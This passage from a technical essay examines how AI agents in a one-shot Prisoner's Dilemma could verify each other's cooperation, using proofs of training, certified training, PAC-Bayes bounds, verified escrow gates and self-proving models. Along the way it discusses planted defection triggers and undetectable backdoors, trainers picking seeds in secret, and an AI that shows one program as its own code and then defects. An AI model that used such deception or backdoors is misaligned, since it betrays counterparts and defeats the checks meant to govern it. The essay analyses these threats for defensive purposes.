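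For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this claim can be more useful than a record of training. Suppose the auditor is DupocBot's owner, S is DupocBot's text d, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network answers C. A loss of at most 0.01 then means the network cooperates with DupocBot with probability at least 99%, which is the condition for the version of DupocBot that accepts random counterparts.

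A low average loss over many texts doesn't show that the network cooperates on each of them. If the average loss on 1,000 texts is 0.01, the total loss of 10 may come from a single text, on which the network would cooperate with a probability of only about 0.00005. The order of the steps keeps the trainer from tailoring the weights to S, but the network can still defect on a text that the auditor didn't choose.

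Other systems certify a model's answer directly, which amounts to a short proof that N(d) = C. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, zkLLM takes less than 15 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights, and the proof is under 200 kB. A newer system, Attestable, handles 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights.

### What repeating a few updates misses

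Proof-of-learning is an older way to document training, and it takes less computation. The trainer saves intermediate weights, and a checker repeats parts of the run. Xia and colleagues point out that this gives only statistical evidence.

*Training Witnesses* makes the approach much more practical. A program running alongside the training writes a signed log with fingerprints of the data and weights at every update, and it repeats a random 1% of updates. Liu and Sharma detected nearly all attacks that changed enough data, according to earlier research, to poison a model. They assume that the trainer may control the whole machine but cannot forge or modify the obfuscated program that signs the log.

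If repeating updates is the only check that would detect a false one, the chance that 500 false updates all go undetected is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But a single false update has a 99% chance of going undetected, and it can change every weight in the network. Checking a cryptographic proof of every update would reveal even one false update, and it doesn't rely on a program running on the trainer's own machine.

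No existing system proves a full training run for a frontier model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that such a proof could be possible within about three years and would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. They propose committing to intermediate results during the run and proving only a random sample of them. Checking 4,605 random entries in a table has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the entries, but about a 95% chance of missing one that affects one entry in 100,000.

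They also want to prove computations done in the floating-point arithmetic that graphics processors use. Existing systems instead convert the network to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. For a small network, a player can avoid this mismatch by using the fixed-point version to play. Akgül and colleagues found that their conversion made a language model only slightly worse at predicting text.

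### Where the weights came from, and what they do

Suppose a flawless proof shows that every update followed the declared program. In the example with one weight, the training target for θx was 1, and the network learned to cooperate for x = 1. Another trainer uses the same program and starting weight, but the target in their dataset is −1. The weight becomes −0.2, and the network defects. Both trainers are honest and both proofs are valid, but if the datasets are secret, the proofs don't show which network cooperates.

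The claim M = Train(D) places no condition on D. Similarly, Allen and colleagues point out that when a program fetches a weather report from the web, cryptography can ensure that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is right.

Proving that the training data met certain conditions can rule out some training histories. Akgül and colleagues can prove that a run used no more than a fixed number of examples with a certain label, such as "medical", and Liu and Sharma can show that a particular text was absent. But the first method requires trusting whoever assigned the labels, and a trainer can get around the second by rewording the text.

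If the dataset, code and seed are all public, the certificate identifies a single network, but the other player still has to find out what that network does. They could repeat the training and run the resulting network on d, or use a theorem to deduce the network's behaviour from the training procedure.

Public data doesn't prevent the trainer from choosing among seeds either. If one seed in a thousand produces a network that defects against DupocBot, a trainer can try a few thousand in private, pick one that does this, and then train honestly with it. The certificate shows that this run took place, but not that it was the only one. The players could prevent this by drawing the seed at random after the trainer has committed to everything else.

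### A succinct argument in place of a formal proof

The remaining question is whether DupocBot could accept a succinct argument instead of the formal proof it now requires. The steps below are inferences from the definitions unless a source is cited.

DupocBot cannot safely search for arguments in the same way it searches for proofs. An exhaustive search for proofs is safe because a false sentence has no valid proof in a sound system, but a false claim can have arguments that a verifier would accept, though they are very hard to find. Liang and colleagues put the security of their system at about 127 bits, which means that a cheat needs roughly 2¹²⁷ attempts. Their certificates are about 140 million bits long, so there are 2¹⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible files, and a great many should pass for a false claim. An exhaustive search would find one, and DupocBot would cooperate with DefectBot.

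The program therefore has to check a file it is given instead of searching. Suppose a program called CheckBot cooperates if it receives a file containing an acceptable argument for the claim "a formal proof of at most k symbols exists that my counterpart cooperates with me", and defects otherwise. Checking a formal proof is a mechanical computation, so a prover who has such a proof can produce the argument. Suppose also that the rules of the game guarantee that CheckBot receives an acceptable file whenever the prover can make one from an existing proof.

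Most of the Löb derivation still works for two CheckBots. The symbol □ₖ still refers to formal proofs, so the properties of provability that Löb's theorem uses don't change. The premise is that CheckBot cooperates if a formal proof of the other's cooperation exists. PA can derive this from the code if it can prove that an honest prover never fails. Liao and colleagues' system doesn't quite meet this condition, because its table check divides by numbers that depend on a challenge and fails if one of them is 0. The probability is negligible, but PA would have to prove that this never happens. CheckBot can avoid the problem by also accepting the formal proof itself. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that two CheckBots cooperate for large k, and the derivation doesn't use the soundness of the cryptographic argument.

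Soundness matters when the counterpart wants to exploit CheckBot. If PA is sound, there is no formal proof that a defecting counterpart cooperates, so nobody can exploit DupocBot. To exploit CheckBot, the counterpart's owner would have to find an argument for a false claim that CheckBot would accept, which is infeasible with realistic computing power if the cryptography is secure. This protection may not last, because Liao and colleagues' commitments rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, a problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

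CheckBot cooperates with DefectBot when it receives certain files, so PA cannot prove that CheckBot defects against DefectBot for every file. PrudentBot would therefore refuse to cooperate with CheckBot if PrudentBot's second condition had to hold for every file. To cooperate, PrudentBot would need a proof about the particular file that CheckBot will receive.

An argument gives a weaker guarantee than a formal proof, but it leaves CheckBot much less to read. A formal proof must include the counterpart's weights, whereas an argument can refer to a short commitment and show that its author knows weights that match it and make the network cooperate. A 200 kB argument would fit into a language model's input of a million tokens.

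The same method could shorten other certificates. When a verifier such as Marabou splits a problem into millions of cases, its certificate may be too long for DupocBot to read, but the certificate's owner could instead send a succinct argument that the checker accepts it. The owner must already have the full certificate, because a succinct argument shortens a proof but doesn't help anyone find one. Nobody has yet proved that a large language model keeps an agreement in every context.

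## Theorems about what training produces

A proof of training ties a network's weights to a procedure, but the other player still has to find out what the network does. A theorem about the procedure could supply the missing part. Suppose somebody proved, once and for all, that

for every dataset D in a class 𝒟 and every seed r, the network Train(D, r) has property P.

A player with a certificate that M = Train(D, r) for some D in 𝒟 could conclude that M has property P without reasoning about M's weights. If P were "cooperates with DupocBot(k)", DupocBot(k) would need little else to cooperate with M.

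The class 𝒟 must exclude some datasets unless P is a property that no data can undo. A training procedure that can teach a network almost anything can also teach it to defect against DupocBot, if the examples reward that. Researchers have proved theorems that hold for every training run, mostly for simple properties that the architecture enforces, and theorems about average behaviour. Certified training instead shapes the weights so that they are easier to verify afterwards.

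### Properties that hold for any weights

If an architecture guarantees P for all weights, P holds even if the training run was unlucky or the trainer was dishonest. A player then only has to check that the counterpart's network has that architecture.

Monotonicity, which means that a network's output never falls when an input rises, is an example. Ladner and colleagues describe competition benchmarks in which verifiers check for it after training, including in networks that estimate how many database entries match a query. A designer can also build it in. ReLU is monotonic, so a ReLU network whose weights are all non-negative is monotonic too. To keep the weights non-negative during training, the program can store a number v for each weight and use v² as the weight.

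Suppose such a network computes the lead of C over D, the difference between the two scores, as

ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(3x₁ − 1) − 0.5.

At (0.2, 0.3) the lead is 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the network cooperates. Raising either input never lowers the lead, so the network also cooperates whenever x₁ is at least 0.2 and x₂ is at least 0.3. The architecture keeps the proof short, because one trace covers infinitely many inputs without case splits. But the proof also depends on the weights. If training had produced −100 instead of −0.5, the network would still be monotone but would defect on every input between 0 and 1.

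Designers can also limit how fast the output changes. A network f is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance δ never changes the output by more than Kδ. If the lead at x is f(x) = 0.5, it stays positive within a distance of 0.5/K. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this distance, |f(x)|/K in general, as the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, their tutorial on these designs, that such a certificate requires a single run of the network.

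K is hard to keep small because the limits of successive layers multiply. Twenty layers with a limit of 1.5 each give K ≈ 3,300, which shrinks the radius in the example to 0.00015. Hu and colleagues keep their tables of weights orthogonal, so multiplying lists of numbers by them preserves the distances between the lists. With suitable functions between the layers, K is then 1 at any depth. They trained image classifiers with one to two billion weights this way, whereas most earlier systems of the kind had at most 32 million. They left out attention because its Lipschitz limit is hard to control, so the design does not carry over directly to language models.

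In practice the tables are only nearly orthogonal. To save computation, Hu and colleagues shorten a calculation in each update, which introduces small errors, and they correct the tables after every pass through the data. A strict proof would have to bound the remaining deviation, which again requires calculating with the final weights.

A Lipschitz bound has the same weaknesses as robustness when used as evidence for DupocBot. A network that always defects satisfies it, and a network that reads code has to react strongly to small changes in that code.

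An output filter, a fixed program that can replace the network's output, also gives a guarantee that holds for any weights. For example, a filter that turns every D into C guarantees cooperation, but the result is a CooperateBot. Filters can also work on inputs. In Ladner and colleagues' report, the safeNLP benchmark's designers suggest that small verified networks could screen what reaches a larger language system. In each case, the guarantee covers the action only to the extent that the filter controls it.

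### Following many runs at once

A theorem can also use what the optimiser does. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies interval arithmetic to the training run itself. It gives every weight a lower and an upper limit, and after each update it computes new limits that contain every value the weight could have reached. An interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one. The method can bound the harm that altered training data can do.

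The one-weight network from the discussion of proofs of training can serve as an example. It cooperates on the input 1 if its weight θ is positive. θ starts at 0, and each update replaces it with

θ − 0.2(θ − t),

where t is the target in the training example. Suppose the other player knows only that t lies between 0.8 and 1. After one update θ lies between 0.16 and 0.2, and after two the interval method puts it between 0.28 and 0.368. So everybody who runs the declared program for two updates with such a target gets a network that cooperates. The trainer who secretly used the target −1 could not show that their data meet the condition.

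This is a theorem about a procedure, and it rules out defection on that input. But the limits move further apart with each update, because θ appears twice in the update and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated numbers. After 13 updates the interval includes negative weights, so the method no longer proves anything, although the true weight always stays between 0 and 1. Writing the update as 0.8θ + 0.2t solves the problem for one weight. In a deep network, each weight's update depends on millions of other weights, and no such simple rewriting is available.

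### No failures in a million trials

Most theorems about learning concern how often a network fails on randomly drawn inputs. The easiest case is a finished network and a set of fresh tests. If the network fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes a million of them with probability

(1 − p)^1,000,000.

If the failure rate is 3 in a million, the chance of seeing no failure in a million trials is about 5%. A player who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

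That is a strong statement about the average, but like the accuracy bounds for the transformer that reads four numbers, it gives no protection when an interested party picks the input. If somebody trained a network to defect only after one particular message, a million random trials would almost certainly miss that message, and the network would pass every trial.

The bound is useful when the input really is random. Suppose a referee will draw the context c at random after the network's owner has committed to the weights. A million trials with DupocBot's text d and other contexts from the same source then bound the chance of defection in the actual encounter. A bound of 3 in a million would be enough for the version of DupocBot that accepts cooperation with probability 0.99. The bound would no longer protect DupocBot if the network's owner could influence c.

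Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If an owner has twenty networks that each defect 3 times in a million, the chance that at least one passes a fresh test is about 64%. Raising the confidence level loosens the bound only somewhat. If the chance of being misled must be no more than one in a billion, the same million trials bound the defection rate at 21 in a million.

The trials must also be independent of the network. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined nine published schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy and fairness, and judged six at least partly vulnerable on this point. A provider who knows the audit data in advance can obtain a valid certificate for a property that does not carry over to new data. Luck and colleagues prove that the property does carry over, up to a small error, if the audit data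 are independent of both the model and its training data.

### A bound from the training data

Training examples cannot serve as fresh tests, because the optimiser fitted the weights to those examples. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this. The more networks the optimiser could have produced, the more likely that one of them fits the sample by luck. A network that takes b bits to describe is one of at most 2^b with descriptions of that length, so the bound gets looser as b grows.

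Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, compute such bounds for models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. Let r̂ be the error rate on the n training examples and r the unknown error rate on new ones. Their bound is equivalent to the following statement, which holds with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the examples:

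kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ (b′ · ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n)) / β)) / n.

Here b′ is b plus a few bits that encode the length of the description, and kl measures how far apart two error rates are:

kl(p ‖ q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In one of their settings, Lamb and colleagues start from a judge with eight billion weights, leave these unchanged, and train a single additional number for each of its 32 layers. Each number takes 2 bits, and a scale that all layers share takes 16, so b is 80 and b′ is 91. Their largest dataset has n = 300,567 examples, and they set β to 0.05. The right-hand side is then

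(63.1 + 9.7) / 300,567 ≈ 0.00024.

If such a judge errs on 16.2% of the training examples, the largest r that satisfies the inequality is about 17.0%. This is close to the best certificate that Lamb and colleagues report for the dataset, a bound of 16.9% for a judge whose measured test error was 16.2%.

Eighty bits can be enough for a model of this size because the eight billion original weights do not count toward the description length, provided they were fixed independently of the sample. An ordinary LoRA update takes far more bits to describe. At two million bits, the right-hand side is about 4.6 and the bound on the error rate exceeds 99%. Lamb and colleagues got no informative bound for LoRA on any model or dataset.

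The guarantee covers new inputs from the same distribution as the sample. Lamb and colleagues note that the sample may include adversarial prompts, but that a change to the monitored model, its system prompt or the distribution of prompts requires a new calculation. A counterpart who writes an input specifically for one interaction is not sampling from any distribution that the bound covers. Somebody could also have planted a trigger in the original weights before the sample existed. The theorem would still hold, because such a rare input would add almost nothing to r.

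### A certificate of flatness

For most networks that people train, bounds of this kind are too loose to be useful. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies an indirect sign that a network will do well on new data. The method applies a few small updates to the finished weights, using random batches of training data, and at each step estimates how much the loss would rise if the weights were nudged in the worst direction. Large fluctuations in this value suggest that the weights sit in a narrow dip of the loss, and such networks tend to do worse on new data. Across 1,152 image classifiers, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the gap between test loss and training loss, compared with 0.58 for the best earlier measure tested.

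The measure also takes much less time to certify than a whole training run. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving it cryptographically for one image classifier would take 89 minutes, while proving all of that network's updates would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

The proof establishes the value of the measure, but the link between that value and performance on new data rests mainly on experiments. Tan and colleagues also assume that the training data are authentic and exclude trainers who forge their dataset. In one of their tests, the measure was about 16 times as high for a network with a planted trigger as for a clean network with the same accuracy, so it can detect some hidden behaviour. But they acknowledge that a trigger outside the normal data may not change the gap between performance on training data and on new data, and that without further assumptions there may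 be no measure that can detect every hidden objective. A player therefore cannot infer from a low value that a network will cooperate on a particular text.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Certified training changes the training objective so that the trained network is easier to verify. It does not require a theorem about all training runs.

Two small networks show what can make one set of weights easier to verify than another. Let the input x lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and let the lead of C over D be

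- network A: ReLU(5x) − ReLU(4x)
- network B: ReLU(x)

For positive x both leads equal x, so both networks cooperate on the whole interval. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for passing an interval through a layer, which is to treat the centre like any other input and multiply the radius by the absolute values of the weights. In A, 5x has centre 2.5 and radius 0.5, while 4x has centre 2 and radius 0.4. Their difference has centre 0.5 and radius 0.9, so the lower limit for the lead is −0.4, which does not prove that A cooperates. In B the lead has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1, so its lower limit is 0.4, which proves that B cooperates.

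Ordinary training does not favour B over A, because the common loss ln(1 + e^(−lead)) is 0.47 for both networks at x = 0.5. Interval-bound training replaces the lead in this formula with its lower limit. The loss is then 0.91 for A and 0.51 for B, so the optimiser moves the weights towards networks like B.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how the method developed. The original version minimised a mixture,

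κ · (loss at the example) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the interval's limit),

and lowered κ from 1 to 0 while it slowly widened the interval. Newer versions replace the first term with the loss at the worst input that a search can find. Plain intervals still give the best results, which is surprising because verifiers have much tighter bounds available.

Certified training makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the main methods for many trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, and found that no method was best in every case. Their results often beat the published ones, which suggests that other researchers had not tuned their settings well. They concluded that recent progress was smaller than the papers had claimed.

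For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained in this way, along with the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the network provably gives the right answer throughout the box. Ladner and colleagues report these figures:

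| Images and box radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 401 |

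Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer, even though the networks were trained to be easy to verify. At radius 2/255, the wider network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images but had a lower certified accuracy and more than twice as many timeouts. It may well be robust on some of the unresolved images, so better verifiers could raise its certified accuracy without any change to the weights.

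Certified training helps with proofs about weights but does not replace them. This is an advantage in a game, because nobody needs to trust the trainer. If the verifier is sound, a network that defects somewhere in the box will fail the check, even if the counterpart lied about how it was trained. An owner who wants others to cooperate could add the lower bound on C's lead, over a whole set of contexts, to the training objective. This would be more directed than training many copies and submitting the one with the shortest proof. However, the sets would have to contain real texts, and the figures in the table are for small changes to single images.

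### Replaying one run

In principle, the players can always prove which weights training produces if they fix the code, the data, the seed and the order of every arithmetic operation. Training is then a deterministic computation, and its execution trace serves as the proof.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, and running the finished network takes about two. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations, while one answer to a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 2 × 10¹⁵. At the checking rate used earlier, the trace of one such answer would take about eight years to check, and the trace of the training run would take roughly 400 billion years.

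All this work produces a list of weights that the counterpart could simply have sent, and the player would still have to run the network on d.

A theorem could save work only if it explained, in fewer steps than the trace, why training on this kind of data leads to cooperation. No known theorem does this for a language model's answer to a chosen text. But for the one-weight network, the argument takes one line, because every update moves θ towards a positive target.

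### What the history can exclude

The best reason to examine the training procedure is that inspecting the finished weights may not reveal everything. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor in some kinds of network that no efficient inspection will detect. A valid proof that the network cooperates on every relevant input would still rule out such a backdoor, because a sound proof allows no exceptions. But nobody has such proofs for large networks, so knowing how a network was trained may be better evidence than any examination of its weights.

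Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verifying the training run as a defence. They stress that the random numbers have to be honest as well as the computation. The verifier can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several parties can draw them together. For two players a joint draw takes three steps:

1. The trainer commits to a random number a.
2. The other player announces a random number b.
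3. The trainer opens the commitment, and both use a + b, modulo some large number, as the seed.

The seed is random if at least one player chose at random. The commitment keeps the trainer from changing *a* after seeing *b*. The players also need a rule against abandoning a run, or the trainer could choose among seeds by abandoning the runs whose seeds it didn't want. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a related protocol in which a prover and a verifier jointly generate random noise that stays inside a commitment.

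If the training data is public and the parties agree on the code and choose the random seed jointly, the trainer has nothing left to choose, and so has no way to teach the network to defect after a secret message. Random trials also become more informative, because nobody has arranged for the network to behave differently outside them. This is an argument about the trainer's motive and opportunity, not a proof, but it addresses deliberately planted triggers, the case where average error rates are most misleading.

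Verifying the training run applies to few real situations. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it works when the trainer supplies only computing power, and that the case where the trainer also supplies the expertise is considerably harder. In a game between two developers, each would normally choose its own data and methods and keep them secret.

Even a training run that both players agreed on in every detail can produce a defector. Ordinary text contains many stories about people who exploit a trusting partner, and a network may learn to do the same although nobody intended it to.

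## A small verified program that decides for the network

A player needs a proof about whatever chooses the other player's action, which doesn't have to be the network. If a short program chooses between C and D while the network only handles communication, the counterpart can prove properties of the program without having to verify the network. Aircraft engineers similarly keep safety-critical software small and separate from the entertainment system.

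In proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys a safety policy. As *BlockCert* (2025) explains, the host checks the proof before running the program, so it does not have to trust the program's author.

### An escrow with two gates

Suppose two companies let language models negotiate for them. Company A has 500 euros, and company B has a key that decrypts a dataset. Each would most like to get the other's item without giving up its own, and each prefers the exchange to no deal. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which C means releasing one's item and D means withholding it. The companies could play it like this:

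1. Both deposit their items with an escrow service, a neutral computer system that holds them.
2. The two networks negotiate in ordinary language for as long as they like.
3. Each company registers a short program, its gate. The service locks both texts and shows them to both sides.
4. Either network can submit a formal proof about the two gates.
5. The service runs both gates. If a gate outputs C, its owner's deposit goes to the other company. If it outputs D, the deposit goes back.

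If both gates are DupocBot(k), each outputs C only when it has a proof that the other outputs C. A real gate would check a submitted proof instead of searching for one. For Löb's theorem to apply, the rules therefore have to guarantee that each gate receives a valid proof whenever there is one with at most k symbols.

It doesn't matter how a network comes up with the proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a proof checker determines with certainty whether each candidate proof is valid, even if the proposer only guessed. No such checker can exist for conclusions that a machine learns from observation.

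Since the networks communicate first, they may not need Löb's theorem. CliqueBot fails when two people write the same idea in slightly different ways, but here one network can send the gate's text to the other, and both companies can register it. DupocBot is more useful when the gates have to differ, for example because A's gate also blocks payments over 500 euros and B's also blocks actions after a deadline.

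Either kind of gate is far easier to reason about than a network. It compares symbols, so rounding cannot change its answer. Its input does not include the conversation, so a proof about it does not have to cover everything the networks might have written. Its text, including a proof checker, might take tens of thousands of symbols, compared with 16 trillion for the weights of the trillion-weight model considered earlier. If the proof system is sound and k is large enough, the design meets five of the six demands on a proof about a network. The sixth remains: the players have to know that the gate is the program that acts.

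A secret trigger gives a network no advantage here. At worst, the network gets its company to register a gate that always withholds, and the other gate then receives no valid proof and withholds too.

This only works if the network cannot affect the gate's output after the service locks the texts. Suppose A's engineers add a cancel button, so that the gate outputs D whenever the network presses it. Nobody can then prove that A's gate outputs C without proving that the network won't press the button, which brings back the original problem of verifying a trained network.

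The gate also does not check whether the deal is a good one. If B's network persuades A's network that a worthless dataset is worth 500 euros, both gates release and A loses its money. A can limit such losses with rules that a program can check, such as a maximum price.

### Programs that language models write

In this design, the network's real decision is which program to get its company to register. Researchers have tested how well language models write programs for games, but those tests did not involve proofs.

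Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's model o4-mini read one player's code and write a Python program for the other player. They ran the program, gave the model the error messages and the results of the game as text, and had it revise the code. Then they did the same for the first player. In three small games, both players always receive the same payoff and only have to settle on the best pair of actions. The programs did so almost immediately, even in a game where the best pair gives each player 11 and one player's mistake can make both lose 30.

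Results were worse on a harder task, in which two agents on a grid have to pick up each piece of food together. Some runs came close to the best observed score of about 0.554, but the average fluctuated and dropped in later steps.

None of these tasks gives a player a reason to defect. The finished programs also do not read each other's code, because only the language model does that, while it writes them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to any program with fixed behaviour, so the same procedure would probably end in mutual defection. Cooperation in a one-shot game needs programs that respond to their counterpart's code when they run, as the gates do.

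Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let the programs read each other's code. They first gave language models the code of 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a program that always cooperates. The best model, again o4-mini, was right about 88% of the strategies when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and about 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

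A language model that is 88% accurate misjudges about 29 of the 239 strategies. Current models would probably do better, but a counterpart that chooses its own program needs only one that the model misjudges. A gate should therefore require a proof from the model rather than rely on its verdict.

The researchers then had the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs for a series of matches and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous program. When they told the model to deceive, its programs used feints but did not score much higher than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and later relied more on the history of play, which does not exist in a one-shot game.

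Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner left open whether code from language models could pass formal verification. It can if the program is very short. The automated system in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* takes a plain-language description of a strategy and produces Lean-checked theorems about the strategy's outcomes.

### Programs recovered from networks

One can also try to turn the network itself into a program, instead of having it write one. *Weights to Code* (2026) does this for a Discrete Transformer, a network designed so that its parts are easy to read as simple operations. The method assembles these operations into a short Python program that solves the same task. MIPS, a method from 2024, had already extracted programs from recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time.

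According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), other researchers have recovered programs from small transformers they had trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages.

For larger language models, extraction is partial. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes using one language model to write Python programs that imitate another model's attention heads. The programs reproduce a substantial fraction of the attention patterns, and some can replace the original heads without changing the model's behaviour much. *BlockCert* attaches a certificate to each replacement for a transformer block, but the certificate covers only how closely the replacement matches the original on a particular dataset.

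Two training runs of 10,000 steps failed to make Somani's whole quotation network follow the rule exactly. A continued run succeeded, but he could then remove both of the small programs in the network without changing any decision.

How much a difference between the network and the program matters depends on which one acts. If the network acts and the program only serves as evidence about it, any difference leaves room for defection. If the program acts, the counterpart needs a proof only about the program, and a difference is a problem only for the owner, who might have preferred the network's choice. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, prefer to let the program act. They think networks will help discover algorithms and proofs, but that the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. They therefore expect that the powerful verified programs people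 deploy will generally not be neural networks.

Nobody has extracted the ability to negotiate from a language model, but the escrow does not require this. The network can still do the negotiating and leave only the final decision to the verified program.

### Answers that come with a proof

The escrow needs somebody to find proofs, and networks can learn to do that. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small transformers to give an answer together with evidence for it. A fixed, handwritten verifier checks the evidence. The verifier must satisfy two conditions:

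- For every question, some prover can convince it of the right answer.
- For every question, no prover can convince it of a wrong answer, except with a small probability s. This holds even for a prover with unlimited computing power that knows how the verifier works.

Their task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 21 the answer is 3, and the proof is the pair of numbers −2 and 3, because

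−2 · 30 + 3 · 21 = 3.

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 3 divides both 30 and 21. Any number that divides both also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore divides 3, so no common divisor can be larger than 3. A wrong answer always fails at least one of the checks, so s is 0.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million weights in several ways and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

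| Training | Right answer | Right answer with valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that pass | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

These percentages are averages over random inputs, and averages did not protect DupocBot in the earlier cases. Relying on them is safe here because the verifier rejects the network's answer when the network fails. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that soundness holds against every prover, and only the success rate depends on the distribution. A network that found valid proofs for 96% of possible deals would miss the other 4%, but a sound gate would still prevent any counterpart from exploiting it.

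Such a proof covers one answer, not what the model does next. A model can prove that 3 is the right divisor and then act on a different number. In the escrow, the gate prevents this by turning the proved sentence directly into an action.

Amit and colleagues also needed a separate model and verifier for each task. For the gates, one proof checker for arithmetic would be enough, since PA can express every sentence of the form "this program releases to that one".

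Rewarding a model when a verifier accepts its output has since become a common way to train large language models. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write problems as logical formulas and query an automatic solver about them. Across 37 benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems it got right in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. Ganguly and colleagues warn that the solver can succeed on a formula that misstates the problem. The escrow avoids this because the gate's code, not the network, specifies the sentence to be proved.

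Another approach, described in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), is to leave the model that solves the problem unchanged and train a second model to write a checkable argument for the first model's answer. A company could likewise use its best negotiator and have a specialised model write the proof.

The verifier should stay a simple program. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested language models as verifiers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected.

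### "You cooperate, and I defect"

Everything so far concerns the program a player shows. In a comment on the essay *Proof of Collusion*, Nisan Stiennon describes an AI that writes DupocBot, presents it as its own source code and asks for cooperation. The other player cooperates, and the AI defects. The proof about DupocBot is valid, but DupocBot doesn't choose the AI's move.

This player has what Duclaux and colleagues call an undetectable deviation, which rules out cooperation. A better proof about DupocBot would not help, because DupocBot's text contains no information about which program controls the player's money.

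Stiennon suggests that a combination of measures could prove that the two programs are the same. Each measure adds something to the trusted base, the set of things that have to work correctly for the guarantee to hold:

| Measure | What it can establish | What the counterpart has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave, an isolated part of a chip that signs a report on the program it runs | This chip is running this program | The isolation, and the secrecy of the manufacturer's signing key |
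| Secure boot, in which each piece of software checks the next one before starting it | The machine started only approved software | The first piece of software, and whoever approves the rest |
| Audits of chip factories | The chips match their design | The auditors, and the chips they did not inspect |
| Efficiently checkable proofs about the chip's design | The design meets its specification | The specification and the proof checker |

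DupocBot by itself requires the counterpart to trust a proof system and a checker. With these measures, the counterpart also has to trust a manufacturer, a factory and several secret keys. No theorem guarantees that these are trustworthy, and an opponent with enough money may be able to compromise one of them.

The measures also don't rule out a second way to act. An enclave can prove that it runs DupocBot while its owner uses another key to empty the same account. With the escrow, the counterpart only needs to know whether the deposit can leave other than through the registered gate, not whether the network "is" DupocBot. The counterpart must still trust the service's operator, hardware and software, though some of the software can come with its own proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro mention seL4, an operating system kernel whose key properties took enormous effort to prove.

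Formal work on commitments has begun to state this assumption explicitly. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras presents a wrapper for AI agents that cannot read each other's code. Each agent declares that it will cooperate or defect, and the wrapper makes the declaration binding. A theorem in Lean shows that declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection in any Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is best for everyone but defecting is safer. The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not a Stag Hunt.

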